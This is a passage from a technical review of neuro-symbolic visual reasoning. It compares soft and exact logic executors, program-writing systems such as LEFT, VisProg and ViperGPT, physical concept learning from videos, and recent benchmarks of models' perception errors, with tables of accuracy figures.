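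In the first test, the executor used the true scene graphs instead of a network's scores. It answered 96% of the questions correctly, and nearly all of the other 4% involved annotation mistakes. Scene graphs contain definite facts, for which soft and exact logic give the same answers, so this test mainly confirms that the programs and the logic are sound.

In the second test, a network had to recognise the concepts using features from a standard object detector. Amizadeh and colleagues trained it from answers alone, by backpropagation through the logic. With correct programs, it answered 51.9% of the test questions correctly. The two tests used different questions, but the gap of about 44 points between their results must come almost entirely from perception. Replacing the correct programs with those of a trained parser lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points.

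They then gave the same questions and detector features to MAC, the step-by-step attention network from the CLEVR comparisons, and to LXMERT, a larger network pretrained on many pictures with text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | All questions | Questions the logic got right | Questions the logic got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft logic | 51.9 | 100 | 0 |
| MAC | 55.4 | 76.3 | 30.5 |
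| LXMERT | 61.1 | 82.1 | 38.4 |

Amizadeh and colleagues treat the last column as a measure of reasoning, because a system has to make up for what the features leave out. Some of the correct answers are probably guesses. On questions with two possible answers, where a guess is right about half the time, MAC scored 58.8% and LXMERT 63.0%. On open questions they scored 18.1% and 25.3%. The features may also have contained enough information to answer some of these questions, and training through the logic may have failed to extract it.

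Knowing what is usual can help when the picture is unclear. If a detector often misses the attribute "broken", a system could learn to trust weak evidence for it in a phrase like "broken wooden chair". Amizadeh and colleagues added a network that reads the concept words in the program and adjusts each score α in a mask. Written as odds, the adjusted score α′ is

$$\frac{\alpha'}{1-\alpha'} = \frac{c}{d(1-c)} \cdot \frac{\alpha^a}{(1-\alpha)^b}$$

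The network sets $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. With $a = b = d = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, for example, the odds become four times as high. A score of 0.30 then rises to 0.63, but a score of 0.01 rises only to 0.04, so the adjustment can't easily make the system detect an object that isn't there. Accuracy rose from 64.7% to 72.0% on questions with two possible answers and stayed at 41.2% on open questions. Consistency across related questions with two possible answers fell from 85.5% to 79.3%.

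### The same logic for pictures, rooms and robots

Earlier systems of this kind needed a programmer to define the operations for each new type of data. *What's Left?* (Hsu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general system called LEFT (Logic-Enhanced Foundation Model). A language model, GPT-3.5, translates each question into first-order logic and names the concepts needed to answer it. For each new name, LEFT creates a small neural network that takes the features of one object, or of two for a relation such as "beside", and returns a score. LEFT's executor runs the logic on these scores, and the networks learn from errors in the answers.

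The executor uses nearly the same rules as the 2019 executor, including minimum and maximum, so training on an error in the answer to "Is there a red cube?" still corrects only one score.

The logic is the same for every type of data, but the network that extracts features varies. Pictures use an object detector, rooms use a network that processes three-dimensional point clouds, and human motion uses a network that tracks the joints of the body. In a room, "left" depends on where the viewer is facing, so the logic includes an operation that turns the viewpoint towards a given object.

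The next table compares LEFT with the best earlier system that had hand-written operations for the task and with a neural network that uses no programs. The robot scores are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | LEFT | Hand-written operations | No programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about CLEVR pictures | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Finding an object in a room | 62.0 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
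| Questions about human motion | 58.2 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Packing objects with a robot arm | 79.3 | 79.7 | 70.8 |

The 67.0% comes from a network that had to distinguish only 485 types of object, while LEFT had to distinguish 607. Another network without programs still reached 64.5%, so LEFT was behind on rooms when every system had all the training data. With 0.5% of the data, however, LEFT scored 41.0%, compared with 17.2% for the best network without programs. With 10%, LEFT scored 59.1%, compared with 52.8%.

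Building in knowledge about the concepts can further reduce the data needed. With a tenth of the CLEVR data, LEFT scored 94.1%, while the 2019 concept learner scored 98.9%. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to the older system's built-in assumptions that there are four kinds of attribute and that an object has only one of each, such as one colour and one shape. LEFT has to learn this from examples. It also learns "front" and "in front of" as two unrelated concepts if the language model uses both names.

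The language model's programs were another source of error. On CLEVR pictures with questions written by people, LEFT answered 78.8% correctly when the program ran, but 69.8% overall, because about one program in nine did not run. LEFT can detect a program that doesn't run and request another, but it can't detect one that runs but doesn't match the question. GPT-3.5, which wrote the programs, is several generations old, so a current model would probably make fewer of both kinds of mistake.

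In their 2025 review, Mao and colleagues explain how actions fit the same scheme. "Put x to the left of y" has a condition that must be true beforehand (the robot is holding x), a result (x is to the left of y) and a learned controller that moves the arm. The result uses the same kind of concept that systems use to answer questions about pictures. They describe one robot system that reused visual concepts learned from images and only had to learn how to move the objects. But most systems for pictures, rooms, motion and robots still share little knowledge. LEFT uses the same logic in all these domains but needs a separate network for "left" in each.

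### Programs that call pretrained recognisers

If a network already recognises cats and chairs, there may be no need to learn these concepts from answers. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, introduced VisProg, in which the language model GPT-3 sees a few example instructions with their programs and then writes a program for a new instruction. The program calls existing vision models and ordinary operations, such as arithmetic. In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) have a language model write Python instead. A simplified program for "What colour is the cat?" might be:

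```
cats = find(image, "cat")
return ask(cats[0], "What colour is this?")
```

`find` returns a definite list of cats, and `ask` sends part of the picture to a model that answers questions. Neither system needs further training, so neither needs a gradient. The program can contain any loop or condition that Python allows. But the system learns no concepts, so if the recogniser gets "to the right of" wrong, it will make the same mistake every time, however many correct answers are available.

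Hsu and colleagues compared these systems with LEFT on three new tasks using CLEVR pictures. LEFT had learned its concepts from ordinary CLEVR questions but had not trained on these tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Finding a described object | Puzzles about several objects | Completing a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT, correct programs | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| LEFT, programs from GPT-3.5 | 94 | 75 | 87 |
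| VisProg | 35 | 27 | 51 |
| ViperGPT | 8 | 34 | 4 |

On the last task, only 40% of ViperGPT's programs ran, and 10% of those gave the right answer. But the comparison favours LEFT, which had trained on pictures of the same few shapes, while the other two used recognisers designed for photographs. Each task also had only 100 examples. The results show that training on answers helps when the pictures are unlike those a recogniser was trained on. They are not evidence that LEFT would do better on photographs of everyday scenes.

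A system can also combine the two approaches by starting with pretrained recognisers and correcting them. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) fine-tunes the object finder and the question-answering model that VisProg programs call. The language model DeepSeek-V3 writes the programs for questions from GQA and two other collections of real pictures. Training starts with programs that call a vision model once and builds up to programs that make four such calls. Amizadeh and colleagues also started with short programs, so the curriculum that the 2019 concept learner needed is still useful for photographs.

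Mao and colleagues see two obstacles to backpropagating through general Python code. Loops and recursion can produce an unmanageable number of possible results, and gradients can vanish or explode when a program runs for a long time. The sampling methods described earlier avoid the gradient problem because they only need to run the code, but they still need enough runs that give the right answer.

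For questions about common objects in photographs, a program that calls pretrained recognisers is the simplest choice, and an exact executor is enough. Soft execution is more useful for a concept that no available recogniser can detect, such as a new machine part or a movement of a robot arm, especially if there are few examples and they have answers instead of labels. If a recogniser can detect the concept but makes many mistakes, it makes sense to fine-tune it on answers, through soft logic or by sampling.

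### Learning mass and charge from videos

Some concepts can't be labelled from a single picture. Two spheres can look the same although one is five times as heavy, and the difference becomes visible only when they collide. *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Physical Concept Reasoner, which learns to infer mass and electric charge from questions and answers. Its input is one main video and four short reference videos of the same objects. It tracks the objects, and a network uses their paths to infer each object's mass and whether each pair has the same charge, opposite charges, or at least one uncharged object.

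A soft executor uses these predictions to answer questions such as "Is the blue sphere heavier than the gray cube?" The network learns from errors in the answers and receives no labels for mass or charge, but the system needs labelled programs to train its question parser. The system learns colours, shapes and collisions first, then mass and charge, and finally how to predict motion.

A question such as "Which event would happen if the purple object were heavier?" implies that there is a purple object and that it isn't heavy. Chen and colleagues turned such implications into extra training programs, which raised accuracy on mass from 80.8% to 86.8% and on charge from 44.8% to 68.1%. These hidden properties remained harder to recognise than colours, shapes and materials, which the system recognised with 96% to 97% accuracy.

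An older system that trained on labelled properties answered 80.5% of factual questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for the new system. The new system did better on predictions, with 62.0% against 56.4%, and both scored 29% on questions about what would have happened under other conditions. People scored 90.6%, 75.9% and 52.9% on the three kinds of question.

Chen and colleagues also filmed 492 real videos with magnets in place of electric charges. After training on this data, their system answered 63.5% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 61.6% for the best of the other models and 90% for people. A network given only the questions scored 50.6%, so much of the system's score could come from the wording. The validation set had only 20 groups of videos, too few to establish a lead of two points. The simulated videos are therefore much better evidence than the real ones that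 soft execution can teach hidden properties.

### Facts about people in photographs

*SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) makes both the facts and the rules soft. It answers questions about named people in photographs, using relations from the online database Wikidata. To find the country where someone works, for example, it might combine "this person works for that company" with "that company is in this country".

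For each question, SoftReason considers 20 candidate entities and 100 relations. It scores every statement of the form "entity, relation, entity", 40,000 in all. It then applies eight learned rules, each chaining two relations. The choice of relations is soft, as in the rule learner of Evans and Grefenstette, but SoftReason never replaces the mixture with definite rules. It repeats the process three times and picks the most probable answer.

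A chained conclusion needs only one linking entity, such as the company in the example, but SoftReason averages over all 20 candidates when it combines the links. If one link has a score of 0.9 and the others have 0, the result is

$$1 - (1-0.9)^{1/20} \approx 0.11$$

The product "or" would give 0.9. The low value doesn't necessarily change the answer, because the system chooses the candidate with the highest score, but that value can't be read as the probability that the conclusion is true.

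SoftReason answered 94.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system in AbdAlmageed's main comparison. The gain on real photographs is large, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from soft logic, because the earlier systems date from 2019 to 2022 and AbdAlmageed tested neither a current general model nor a version of SoftReason without the learned rules. SoftReason correctly answered 98.2% of the questions that need two relations and 93.2% of those that need one, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty here.

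Besides answers, the training used known facts from Wikidata as labels for the 40,000 scores, and the system ran without the database only at test time. A photograph doesn't show where a company has its offices, so the network must have stored such facts in its parameters during training. It is unclear how well the method would work for people who were not in the training data.

### Soft constraints for text problems

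"Soft logic" can also refer to methods that don't use gradients. In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates a written logic problem into formal statements, which go to an exact solver. A single wrong translation can make the statements contradict each other, so that no solution exists. The system therefore gives each statement a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for statements the language model was more certain about when it wrote them. If the statements conflict, the solver keeps the consistent set with the largest total weight.

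Each remaining statement is simply true, so an exact solver can still check every step. But no error passes back to the language model, and the system learns no concepts. The next table shows accuracy with GPT-5.4 on 200 problems from each of four collections. "Exact solver" in the table is Logic-LM, an earlier system that also uses a language model to translate the problem for a solver.

| Problems | Written reasoning by the model | Exact solver | Weighted statements |
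|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ProofWriter | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| FOLIO | 74.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Logical deduction | 76.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

On most of these collections, using a solver helps more than the choice of weights, which seems to matter little. With a smaller language model, giving every statement the same weight lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while removing the filter for malformed statements lowered it by up to 16.5.

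In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about exact execution. Their language model extracts facts from legal or medical texts, and an exact program derives the answer. Exact execution accounted for most of the improvement on problems with several steps. Checking the extracted facts against the source mainly helped the system decide when not to answer. An exact program can't correct false facts it is given, whether a language model misreads a contract or a vision model misreads a photograph.

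### Where current models fail on pictures

General models now answer most simple visual questions correctly without writing a program. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 short questions that people find easy, 316 of them with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of all the questions right on a single try.

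The models were less reliable when they had to answer all four variants of a question correctly, four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra managed this for 92.4% of the groups of variants, and the fifth-best model for 80.5%. On purely visual questions, they scored 90.2% and 69.9%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested current models on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

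Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The largest groups were errors about a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one gave nearly the same total. The percentage also depends on which questions were used. More than half had pictures, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the percentage does not estimate how often perception causes errors in ordinary use.

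Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning, its reliability on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This agrees with the much older GQA experiment, where perfect logic could not make up for poor perception. A better executor, soft or exact, would therefore fix few of the visual errors unless it improved the model's perception.

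The models' errors don't show that they lack concepts such as "mug" or "left of". A model without the concept should fail on all four variants in a group, but each of the 12 best models failed on only one variant in 61% to 85% of the groups where it made any error. More than half of the miscounts were off by one, and hidden or overlapping objects caused some of the mistakes. A learned embedding of "mug" would not help if the detector missed a mug behind another one.

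Training on answers might still improve perception, because the error can pass back through the concept to the network that extracts the features. Kelly and colleagues did not test this or any system with a separate executor. They also gave the models no tools, so it is unknown how many of the miscounts a good object detector and a one-line `count` would have prevented.
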